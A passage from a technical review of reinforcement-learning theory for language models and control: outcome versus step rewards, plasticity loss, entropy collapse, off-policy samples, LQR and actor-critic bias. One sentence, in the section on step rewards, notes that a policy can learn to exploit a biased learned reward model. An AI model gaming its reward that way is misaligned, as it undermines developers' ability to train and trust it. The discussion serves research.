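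When training can retry each prompt, it needs about $(1/Q_q(\varepsilon) + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ reward checks to reach error $\varepsilon$. In the example, this number is manageable for 7% error but far too large for 3%.

A better algorithm can't remove the barrier in the worst case. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that any method that learns from outcome rewards can need nearly this many checks. They also prove that with fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples, any pretraining method can leave the quantile at $k^{-N}$, the level of random guessing. With somewhat more examples than that, ordinary pretraining achieves error $\varepsilon$, so reinforcement learning can add little. These bounds are for the hardest distribution of prompts. Real prompts may have more in common, so that learning to answer some helps with others.

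Their experiment tested this on a synthetic task with responses of 128 tokens, 32 choices per token, and prompts clustered around 32 centres. After pretraining, the model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$ at four of the centres. They then trained it with on-policy policy gradient for 4,000 steps of 1,024 samples each. With outcome rewards, the average success probability at those centres stayed at zero and the overall error levelled off. With a reward for each correct token, the success probability rose and the error kept falling.

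The sample count partly explains the first result. About half a million of the samples would have come from the four centres, far too few to find a response with probability below $10^{-12}$. Training on the other 28 centres could still have helped, because the model shares its weights across prompts, but it didn't.

They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. The trained model had a higher quantile over most of the range, but both had a quantile of zero at small $\varepsilon$. This is weaker evidence because they estimated each probability from 64 attempts, and a model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all 64 more than half the time.

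### Rewarding each step

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's process reward is 1 for as long as the response so far matches the correct one. A learner can therefore settle the first token before it tries the second. With ten possible tokens and a length of 20, blind guessing takes about $10^{20}$ attempts to find the full response, or three million years at a million attempts per second. With process rewards it takes about $20 \times 10 = 200$ token guesses. (The margin adds the same factor of $1/\gamma^2$ to both.)

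A good base model narrows the difference:

| Chance of each correct token | Chance of the full response | Responses tried with outcome reward | Tokens tried with process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{20}$ | 200 |
| 0.5 | about one in a million | about 1,000,000 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | about 8 | about 22 |

The amount of training needed with process rewards thus depends on the base model's lowest token probability on a prompt, while the amount needed with outcome rewards depends on the product of all its token probabilities.

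But this process reward is nearly as informative as a label. Anyone who can check every prefix against the correct response can reconstruct that response in a couple of hundred guesses and train on it directly. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume such a reward is available and accurate, and leave open how to learn one.

Either people have to mark the steps, which takes a lot of work, or a model has to score them. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that these models can be biased or badly calibrated, and that a policy can learn to exploit them. A program that checks final answers is harder to exploit. Developers can also train the step-scoring model on final answers alone, but *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that this brings back the credit-assignment problem inside the reward model.

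### When a final mark is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a polynomial factor in the length of the sequence. This result seems to contradict the barrier.

For example, suppose an exam has 20 questions with ten options each, and we see only the total scores of randomly completed answer sheets. With 1,000 sheets, each option appears about 100 times, and sheets with the right option for a given question score one point more on average than those without it. We can therefore work out which options are right without seeing any question marked separately. If we instead see only whether each sheet passed, and passing requires all 20 answers to be right, we would need about $10^{20}$ sheets to see one pass.

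Jia and colleagues' method is similar. From a fixed dataset of $n$ sequences with known totals, it finds step rewards whose sums best fit those totals, then passes them to an algorithm designed for step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most a constant times

$$N^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the data include that action in that state. In the exam with total scores, $C$ is at most 10, even though any particular answer sheet has a probability of only $10^{-20}$.

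Large errors in the fitted rewards are unlikely if many different beginnings lead to the same state and many continuations follow it. Errors could in principle cancel within a sequence, with early steps scored too high and later ones too low, but they would have to cancel for every combination of beginning and continuation.

In a language model, the state is usually the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage condition, applied to tokens, essentially requires coverage of whole sequences. For the 20-token response, $C$ is $10^{20}$ under uniform data, and the two results agree. Outcome rewards are enough when the data already cover the states and actions that matter, but learning from them can take exponentially many samples when the data contain almost no correct responses.

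Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the barrier computational rather than statistical because their lower bound also counts queries to a learned reward model. Even a learner that already had a perfect reward model might have to search through exponentially many responses to find one that scores 1.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended the positive result to learners that collect their own data. The number of episodes required grows with $N^3/\varepsilon^2$ and with coverability, a coefficient that measures how well a single distribution over states and actions could cover every policy under consideration. If the policies include one for each of the $10^{20}$ possible responses, the coefficient is also $10^{20}$. The algorithm, which is not policy gradient, deliberately explores promising options and needs a rich enough set of candidate value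 functions. Its general version also has to solve an optimisation problem with no known efficient method.

They also found a two-step problem in which the equivalence fails. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of reward parameters when the learner sees the reward for each step, but exponentially when it sees only the total. The step-reward algorithm relies on the mathematical form of the individual rewards, which is lost when they are added together.

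Developers can also estimate a reward for each step by completing the response many times from before and after the step and measuring the change in success rate. This change is the step's advantage, and Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding steps by their advantage under any policy leaves the best policy unchanged. But if the policy that completes the responses almost never succeeds, nearly all the estimates will be zero, so training still gets little signal.

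### Tests on language models

If the barrier applies to real models, dividing credit more cleverly within a response should help mainly on problems the model sometimes solves. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test. GRPO credits all tokens in a response equally. The paper's method gives tokens where the model's top two options were close more of the credit for a good response and less of the blame for a bad one. The researchers grouped competition problems by how often a GRPO-trained model solved them, then measured accuracy on separate samples.

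| GRPO's success rate | Gain for MiniCPM5-2B (points) | Gain for Qwen3-4B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Up to 25% | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| 25% to 75% | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| Above 75% | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the new method also produced answers two to three times as long, so Liu and colleagues can't separate the effect of better credit assignment from that of longer reasoning.

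In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which tokens are worth crediting and proved that, on average, a token carries no more information about the final reward than its entropy. If a model is almost certain of its next token, learning whether the answer was right can hardly change the probability of that token. A high-entropy token may still be irrelevant to the reward, as when the model chooses between two synonyms.

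They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only selected tokens. Within rewarded responses, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy ones to reach the same average accuracy on AIME 2024. It also did worse when the model had 32 attempts at each problem. These results agree with the bound, but they don't rule out the simpler explanation that tokens the model is already sure of produce small updates however much credit they receive.

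## Agents whose training data change as they learn

Even with perfect credit assignment, a policy-gradient learner's training data would change as it learns. For example, an agent that learns to leave the first room of a maze starts to collect data from the second. If the policy is a neural network, each update also changes the features the network computes from the new data. Those features are still partly shaped by data the agent no longer encounters.

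### Learning one skill at a time

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes a case simple enough to solve exactly. A policy chooses between two actions in each of two contexts. The reward is 1 for action 1 in the first context and for action 2 in the second, and 0 otherwise. Each context has its own weight, and the two also share a weight. Raising the shared weight makes action 1 more likely in both contexts, which increases the expected reward in the first and reduces it in the second.

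Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of the right action in each context, and write $g_k = J_k(1-J_k)$. Under exact gradients,

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = g_1\,(2g_1 - g_2), \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = g_2\,(2g_2 - g_1).$$

The negative terms come from the shared weight. If $g_2$ is less than half of $g_1$, performance in the second context gets worse while the first one improves. With cross-entropy the shared weight causes just as much conflict between the two gradients, but the equation for the second context becomes

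$$\frac{dJ_2}{dt} = g_2\,\big[2(1-J_2) - (1-J_1)\big],$$

and a low $J_2$ now makes the bracket larger.

Suppose the policy starts with $J_1 = 0.2$ and $J_2 = 0.05$. Under policy gradient, $J_2$ falls to about 0.008 while the policy masters the first context. Total performance then hardly moves for a long time before the second context takes off. These are the times at which $J_2$ reaches one half:

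| Training | With the shared weight | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 155 | 25 |
| Cross-entropy | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Sharing a weight between contexts does no harm when learning from labels (here it helps slightly), but it makes policy gradient six times slower. The long plateau occurs only when the contexts conflict and the learning signal is weaker at lower performance. Schaul and colleagues also removed the plateaus by sampling actions uniformly at random instead of from the policy, which kept the reward but meant that the data no longer depended on performance.

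More contexts make this worse. With eight, the learning curves looked like staircases, and each step took exponentially longer than the one before. The skills learned last had lost probability throughout the earlier stages.

It is less clear how often this happens in large networks. Schaul and colleagues suspected that it explains some plateaus in Atari games, but noted that many complex tasks show none. Plateaus also occur in supervised learning. Deep linear networks, for example, learn the components of their target one after another, much as matrix factorisation adds one rank at a time.

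### Networks that stop learning

Changing training data can cause lasting damage to a network as well as temporary plateaus. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Igl, Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this without using reinforcement learning. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs and altered the data only in the first 1,000. In one version, the dataset started small and grew. In two others, many labels were wrong at first and became correct over time. After 1,500 further epochs on clean data, training accuracy was almost normal, but test accuracy was still clearly lower. This couldn't happen in logistic regression, because gradient descent approaches the same maximum-margin direction from any starting point.

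If the outputs are fine and the features are damaged, a fresh network can learn to copy the outputs and form its own features. Igl and colleagues therefore trained a fresh network this way periodically during PPO training, and scores improved on unseen levels of several games. In *Climber*, one of these games, test scores rose although training scores did not.

Other agents lose the ability to learn even their training task, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The environment stayed the same for all 50 million time steps. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the robot was failing every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant. The same group saw a similar decline in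 supervised learning, when a network had to learn thousands of image-classification tasks in sequence. So changing data can be enough to cause the problem, even without reward. A reinforcement learner produces such data as it learns, while a supervised learner encounters it only if someone supplies it.

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, looked inside PPO agents as they collapsed. They trained agents on six Atari games and on simulated robots, with five random seeds per setting, and measured the last hidden layer of the policy network in three ways:

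- the feature rank, which is the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the layer's activations;
- the number of dead units, which give the same output for every input in a batch;
- capacity loss, which is the error that remains when a copy of the network trains for a fixed time on an unrelated target.

Feature rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot settings. Capacity loss also grew, rising steeply around the time the rank collapsed. Moalla and colleagues changed the number of passes PPO made over each batch to vary how strongly the network fitted it before moving on. With more passes, the decline came earlier, and performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the four robot tasks. This test doesn't isolate the effect of changing data, because more passes also mean more gradient steps.

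In one Atari run, all the units in the last hidden layer of the collapsed policy's network were dead, so the network gave every state the same nearly uniform distribution over actions rather than becoming certain of a bad action. PPO's clipping didn't prevent this, because it limits the change in the policy only at the states in the batch and treats each state separately. Once the features of different states point in the same direction, an update for one state changes the policy in all of them.

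Moalla and colleagues then added a penalty on how much the features changed during each batch. Feature rank rose, fewer units died, and performance no longer collapsed on two games where it had before. This result is better evidence that poor features contribute to the collapse than the correlations were. The networks were small, though, and had no normalisation layers, so the result may not apply to transformers.

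Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested remedies that had worked in other settings. Their PPO agents collected jewels in small mazes that changed between rounds. Even when the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones, an agent that kept its weights ended up performing worse than one that restarted from scratch. Resetting only the last layer didn't help. Plasticity injection, which adds a fresh output layer and freezes the old one, did worse than doing nothing. The better methods kept the weights small or close to their initial values, and weight growth predicted plasticity loss well.

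### No agreed cause

Researchers still disagree about why plasticity disappears. *AltNet* (late 2025) called the precise cause unknown, and Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) that most proposed causes have counterexamples.

Grieco and colleagues propose that sharpness rises in PPO agents with continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, because the spread of those actions shrinks. These agents usually draw each action from a bell curve whose centre the network sets and whose width $\sigma$ is a separate parameter that tends to shrink during training. A typical action lies about $\sigma$ from the centre, so the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the centre is about $\sigma/\sigma^2$, or $1/\sigma$. Under some conditions on the averages involved, Grieco and colleagues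 prove that the gradient grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma$ and the sharpness at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the largest stable step size for plain gradient descent shrinks about a hundredfold.

They also report that existing remedies work partly because they affect $\sigma$. But $\sigma$ can't fully explain the collapse, since Atari agents collapse too, and they have no $\sigma$ because they choose from a list of buttons.

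Much of the earlier evidence comes from value-based methods, which learn to predict future reward and choose actions from the predictions. Kumar and colleagues (2021, as described by Moalla and colleagues) found that the feature rank of such networks falls during training. But these networks have an additional source of instability, because their training targets include their own predictions. *Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-gradient Q-learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual update isn't the gradient of any explicit loss, so the standard tools for studying implicit bias don't apply. In its small examples, the update can turn a global minimum of the nominal loss into a saddle point, and training then moves away from it. By contrast, policy gradient with exact gradients climbs a fixed function.

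The remedies and failures also differ. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three control tasks and trained agents that rely on learned values. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, but in the noisiest settings unstable value learning did more damage than loss of plasticity. Findings about value networks are therefore weak evidence about methods such as GRPO, which do not use a value network.

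### Entropy in language-model training

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the prompts usually stay the same and the responses change. The most familiar change is that the responses become less varied. Researchers track this with the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions, which usually falls fast without some intervention. The loss of variety limits later learning, because when a policy always gives the same answer, there is no different answer to compare it with.

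Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relation between entropy $H$ and the score $R$ on held-out problems:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

Eleven open models from four families, trained with no KL penalty, lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run. A curve relating score $R$ to entropy $H$, $R = b - a e^{H}$, was fitted to the first 36 steps and predicted the next 200 with an error of about 1%. Since entropy can't go below zero, the curve implies that the score can't exceed $b - a$.

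The logit equation explains why entropy falls. For a softmax policy with free logits, *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the effect of a policy-gradient step on entropy. With $A_a$ for the advantage of output $a$, it amounts to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\sum_a \pi_a^2\, A_a\,(\log \pi_a + H).$$

The last bracket is positive for outputs that are likelier than a typical one and negative for rarer ones, so rewarding a likely output lowers entropy and rewarding a rare one raises it. The policy from the start has probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on answers A, B and C. If C is correct, entropy rises at a rate of 0.03. If A is correct, it falls at a rate of 0.10. A pretrained model's likely answers are often its good ones, so the second case dominates, and Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between probability and advantage was mostly positive throughout training.

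The fitted curve doesn't show whether low entropy limits performance or the two just change together, because any two quantities that change quickly and then level off will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) derives a similar rule for entropy but concludes that entropy changes aren't directly related to performance.

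Interventions are more informative. Cui and colleagues singled out the small fraction of tokens that contribute most to the covariance. One method, Clip-Cov, drops some of them from the update, and another, KL-Cov, penalises large changes to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library they used, gives average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
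|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the baseline's after the baseline's had levelled off. But keeping entropy up is not enough by itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of many training runs, describes one run in which entropy stayed healthy while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell, and others in which low entropy accompanied useful sharpening. In another run, Clip-Cov produced an early gain, but the responses later got shorter anyway.

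### A kernel analysis of post-training

The entropy formula treats each context separately, but a language model shares its weights across all of them. Tomihari studied the effects of this sharing with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much an update on one example changes the model's predictions on another. Theorists have used this kernel widely to study supervised learning.

A language model turns the text so far into a feature vector $\phi$, and a final layer, the classifier, turns $\phi$ into logits. The kernel therefore has two parts. The first comes from changing the classifier and depends only on the inner product of the two texts' feature vectors. The second comes from changing the features and depends on the classifier's weights.

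Tomihari proves that rewarding a token in one context raises its log-probability in another context more than any other token's, provided the two contexts' feature vectors have a positive inner product. This holds even if the contexts are unrelated. Rewarding "therefore" in a proof would then favour "therefore" in a recipe. Feature vectors do tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Since the model tends to sample tokens that are already likely, positive rewards make those tokens even more likely.

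This explanation is incomplete because GRPO gives below-average responses negative advantages, and the same mechanism then lowers the probability of their tokens everywhere. Determining which effect is larger requires something like the covariance argument.

Tomihari fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on instructions and then trained it with GRPO, using a public reward model as the true reward. The entropy of the response's first token fell in every epoch. It averaged 1.5 after one epoch on high-reward data, compared with 2.4 on low-reward data, although the prompts in the two groups may have differed from the start. When each model was scored on the best of several responses, the GRPO model's lead over the fine-tuned model shrank as the number of responses grew. Part of the gain in reward therefore came from concentrating on good responses the fine-tuned model could already produce.

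The second part of the kernel, which can distinguish between contexts, depends on the classifier, so Tomihari trained the classifier alone before training the whole model. The first stage barely raised the reward, but in the next epoch the model improved more than it did under ordinary GRPO. The test covers one model and three runs, and the classifier stage was extra training.

The idea came from supervised fine-tuning, where training the classifier first helps by protecting the pretrained features and enlarging the classifier's weights. It also worked here, but not for those reasons. The features changed as much as under ordinary GRPO, and the overall size of the classifier's weights hardly changed. The largest changes were to tokens that mark structure, such as the end of a text or the start of an appendix.

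### Samples that are no longer on-policy

All of this assumes that the current policy produces the training data, which is only approximately true in large training systems. Generating responses is slow, so developers often let some machines keep generating while others update the weights, and a response may be several updates old by the time the model trains on it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies responses replayed from earlier policies as off-policy data. Even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients can round numbers differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

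Let $\mu$ be the distribution that actually produced the samples. Without a correction, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

which equals the gradient of expected reward only if $\mu = \pi_\theta$. If $\mu$ never changed and rewards were never negative, this would be supervised learning on examples weighted by reward, with a loss that is convex in the logits. It would also have a different solution. In the earlier example, where two correct answers started at 0.3 and 0.1, on-policy training put all the probability on the likelier one. Training on samples from the frozen starting policy would end at 0.75 and 0.25.

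Negative advantages are more dangerous when the samples come from a frozen policy than when they come from the current one. In on-policy training, a bad output is sampled less often as its probability falls, so the updates lower its logit more and more slowly. If a frozen sampler produces that output 20% of the time, the updates keep lowering its logit at an almost constant rate, long after the current policy has stopped producing it.

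The exact correction multiplies each sample by $\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)$, which for a long response is a product of ratios over all the tokens. If the two policies' probabilities differ by 1% on each of 1,000 tokens, in random directions, the product typically differs from 1 by a factor of about 1.4. With 5% differences the factor is about 5, and if 1% differences all go in the same direction, it is about 21,000. PPO and GRPO usually correct each token separately instead, which avoids these extremes but ignores the fact that the two policies would also have reached different partial responses.

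Existing theory covers simpler versions of the problem. Chung and colleagues' proof allows a separate sampler in a bandit, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's allows one when only a final linear layer is trained. Neither result covers a transformer trained on stale responses with negative advantages and token-by-token corrections.

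## Which optimal policy is found: linear control and actor-critic

The states a policy visits during training affect how fast it learns and, when several policies are equally good, can also determine which one training finds. Theorists have worked out examples in a classic control problem. They have also found a different bias in actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of each action's value (the critic).

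### The linear quadratic regulator

The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the problem of steering a linear system towards zero at the lowest cost. At each step the controller sees a state vector $x_t$ and chooses a control vector $u_t$. The system then moves to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad \text{and the total cost is}\quad \sum_t \big(x_t^\top Q\, x_t + u_t^\top R\, u_t\big).$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the system, $Q$ sets the cost of a nonzero state, and $R$ sets the cost of control. A linear controller sets the control to $u_t = K x_t$, and policy gradient adjusts the matrix $K$.

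Suppose a cart is at distance $x$ from its target, a controller moves it by $u = Kx$ at each step, and each step has cost $x^2 + u^2$. With $K = -1$, the cart reaches the target in one step at a total cost of $2x_0^2$, where $x_0$ is the starting distance. The best controller uses $K = -0.618$, which covers 62% of the remaining distance at each step and has a total cost of $1.618\,x_0^2$. If $K$ is 0 or higher, or $-2$ or lower, the cart never converges to the target and the total cost is infinite.

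If engineers know $A$ and $B$, they can compute the best $K$ directly. Policy gradient can do without that knowledge, but the cost isn't convex in $K$. With three or more state dimensions, two controllers can each have a finite cost while the controller halfway between them has an infinite one. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that gradient descent finds the best controller $K^*$ anyway. Their proof relies on the inequality

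$$C(K) - C(K^*) \le \lambda\, \|\nabla C(K)\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\|\Sigma_{K^*}\|}{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma_0)^2\; \sigma_{\min}(R)}.$$

Here $C$ is the average cost, $\Sigma_0$ is the average of $x_0 x_0^\top$ over the starting states, $\Sigma_{K^*}$ is the sum of the same average over each step of the best controller's path, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is a matrix's smallest singular value.

For a softmax bandit, the corresponding inequality contains the best output's probability, which can become tiny during training. In LQR, $\lambda$ is constant, so each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error, which therefore shrinks exponentially instead of like $1/t$. The starting controller must already be stable, meaning its cost is finite, and the steps must be small enough to keep it stable. Fazel and colleagues also proved convergence when the learner can only run simulations.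 The learner tries random changes to $K$ and estimates the gradient from the resulting costs. The number of simulations it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

The constant $\lambda$ is finite only if the starting states cover every direction and every control has a cost. Later analyses typically made the same two assumptions. These also leave only one optimal controller, so the question of implicit bias couldn't arise. Much of the work on LQR is still about efficiency. For example, *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (Song, Gros and Iannelli, 2025) studies how to estimate gradients from noisy data.

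### Training from too few starting states

Razin and colleagues dropped both conditions. In their setting, the training states leave some directions out, control is not penalised ($R = 0$), and the controller can push the state in any direction. The best response to any state is then to send it to zero in one step, so a controller minimises the training cost exactly when $(A + BK)x_0 = 0$ for every training state $x_0$. Infinitely many controllers satisfy this condition, because it does not constrain how they act in the directions the training states leave out.

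To compare these controllers, take perpendicular unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ that span the directions missing from training. The optimality measure is

$$E(K) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \|(A + BK)\,v_i\|^2,$$

which is zero if the controller also sends every unseen state to zero in one step. Razin and colleagues divide it by the score of a baseline controller, which is perfect on the training states and applies no control in the missing directions. A ratio of 1 means that the controller does no better than this baseline on unseen states, and 0 means that it handles them perfectly.

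Each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of the states visited in that round of training. So if $K$ starts at zero, it applies no control to a state perpendicular to every state visited so far. This is the least-squares argument with visited states in place of training inputs, except that the system and the current controller together determine which states training visits.

### A two-dimensional example

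Suppose we train for two time steps from the single starting state $(1,0)$, with $B$ equal to the identity matrix. The missing direction is $(0,1)$.

If $A$ is also the identity, the state stays where it is unless the controller moves it. Every state visited in training then lies on the first axis. The controller learns to cancel the first coordinate and learns nothing about the second. If we later start the system at $(0,1)$, it stays there forever, and the ratio is 1.

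Now let $A$ swap the two coordinates. Without control, the state goes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and back, so training visits both directions. Suppose the current controller sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,a)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(b,0)$, with $a = b = 1$ at the start. The training cost and its derivatives are

$$J = 1 + a^2 + a^2b^2, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = 2a(1+b^2), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial b} = 2a^2 b.$$

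The derivatives start at 4 and 2. With a learning rate of 1/4, the one Razin and colleagues use in their proof, a single step takes $a$ to 0 and $b$ to 1/2. The training cost is now at its minimum and both derivatives are zero, so training stops. The ratio is $b^2 = 1/4$, so the controller has partly learned to handle a starting state it never trained from.

It learned this only because the initial controller was bad. A perfect controller would have sent $(1,0)$ straight to zero and never visited $(0,1)$. The final controller therefore depends on how quickly training removes the initial mistake. Under gradient flow, $a^2 - b^2 = 2\ln b$ throughout training, so when $a$ reaches 0, $b$ is about 0.753 and the ratio is 0.57. Small steps reach the same training cost as one large step, but the resulting controller is worse on unseen states.

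| Controller | Control applied at $(1,0)$ | Control applied at $(0,1)$ | Squared norm of $K$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | $(0,-1)$ | $(0,0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient flow | $(0,-1)$ | $(-0.25,0)$ | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| One large step | $(0,-1)$ | $(-0.5,0)$ | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Perfect on both | $(0,-1)$ | $(-1,0)$ | 2 | 0 |

The baseline that ignores the missing direction is the minimum-norm controller. It is the counterpart of the solution gradient descent finds in linear regression. Policy gradient doesn't find it here, because $K$ is built from visited states and those include $(0,1)$. Razin and colleagues leave open whether policy gradient minimises some other measure of complexity. In this example, any such measure would have to depend on the step size, since different step sizes lead to different controllers.

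The cost function matters too. If only the first coordinate has a cost, the training cost becomes $1 + a^2b^2$. The derivatives for $a$ and $b$ are then equal at the start, and one update with a learning rate of 1/2 takes both $a$ and $b$ to zero. The controller is perfect in both directions even though the cost now depends on fewer states. Giving every step equal credit adds noise in long responses, but it helps here because both moves need the same correction.

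Penalizing control can remove the tie. Suppose control is penalized as heavily as distance, as it was for the cart, and the task never ends. In the swapping system, the best controller shrinks the state to 38% of its length at each step while the coordinates keep swapping. Its path covers both directions, so only one controller is optimal even with a single starting state. In the identity system, the best path stays on the first axis, so infinitely many controllers still tie.

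### Larger systems and neural networks

The swapping system generalises to one that cycles through all $D$ axes. For a horizon of $H$ steps, where $H$ is a multiple of $D$, Razin and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most

$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}.$$

With five dimensions, the bound is 0.64 for 5 steps and about 0.03 for 45. Longer runs help because they pass through every direction many times. As in the two-dimensional example, the proof uses a learning rate at which training finishes in one step.

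Most systems aren't designed to explore, so Razin and colleagues also studied random ones, in which each entry of $A$ is drawn from a normal distribution. The first $D$ states of an uncontrolled run then span the whole space with probability 1. They proved that, on average, one policy-gradient step improves the controller on unseen states by a fraction $\eta H(H-1)/D$ of the baseline's score, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. But the theorem requires extremely small learning rates, so for five dimensions and five time steps, the largest improvement it guarantees is about 1.5 parts in 100 billion. The theorem also covers only the first step of training.

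The simulations are better evidence. They used 20 seeds, with five dimensions and five steps. The ratio stayed at 1 for the identity system and fell substantially, though not to zero, for the cycling and random systems. Random systems often improved less than the cycling one, which the theory doesn't explain.

Razin and colleagues then trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum upright and to make a simulated quadcopter hover. An untrained network applies almost no control, so both fall at first, and training includes states below the starting ones. The trained controllers were nearly perfect from starting states lower than any starting state used in training. The quadcopter controller also worked from some starting states displaced sideways, though its performance varied with how far these were from the training states.

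The training task allowed other outcomes. By changing the objective, Razin and colleagues produced networks that did well from the training states but failed from the new ones. Exploration during the early falls is a plausible reason why ordinary training didn't produce such networks. But neural networks also tend to respond similarly to similar states, which could account for part of the result.

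### Actor-critic and high-entropy policies

In LQR, the bias depends on which states training visits. When there are only a few actions to choose from, optimal policies can also differ because two actions may be equally good in the same state. Exact policy gradient with a softmax puts all the probability on whichever of the two starts out more likely. In *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, Hu, Ji and Telgarsky proved that a simple actor-critic method tends to keep some probability on both, even though its objective doesn't reward entropy.

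Their critic estimates the value $\hat Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy. The actor adds a multiple of that estimate to each logit:

$$\theta_{s,a} \leftarrow \theta_{s,a} + \eta\, \hat Q(s,a).$$

When each state has its own logits, this update is the same as natural policy gradient. It doesn't scale each logit's change by the action's probability, so the logits of two actions with equal values increase by the same amount, and the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If two correct answers start at 0.3 and 0.1, they end at 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky's method starts with all logits at zero, which makes all actions equally likely, so with a perfect critic it would end up splitting the probability evenly among the actions tied for best in a one-state problem.

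The update is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that limit each step by a chosen measure of distance instead of the ordinary length of the parameter change. Here the distance is KL divergence. In each state, the new policy is the one that maximises

$$\eta \sum_a \pi(a)\, \hat Q(a) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{old}}),$$

and solving this gives exactly the update above.

A short calculation for a bandit shows why this preserves the alternatives. In the limit of small steps, $\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_a = r_a - V$, where $V$ is expected reward. Let $\bar\pi$ be any optimal policy and $V^*$ the best reward. Then

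$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi, \pi) = -\sum_a \bar\pi_a\,(r_a - V) = -(V^* - V) \le 0.$$

The policy therefore never moves away from any optimal policy, including the one that divides its probability evenly among the correct answers. If the policy starts out uniform over $k$ actions, its divergence from that even policy stays at most $\ln k$. Under ordinary policy gradient, this divergence can go to infinity as the probability of one of the correct answers goes to zero.

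### Learning without a mixing assumption

Hu and colleagues extended this argument to problems with many states and a critic that learns from samples. Let $\bar\pi$ now be the optimal policy with the highest entropy, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. With high probability, the divergence from $\bar\pi$ to the current policy, averaged over the states $\bar\pi$ visits, stays below

$$\ln k + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

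throughout training. Standard proofs for mirror descent also produce this divergence term but usually discard it, because they only need to bound the reward.

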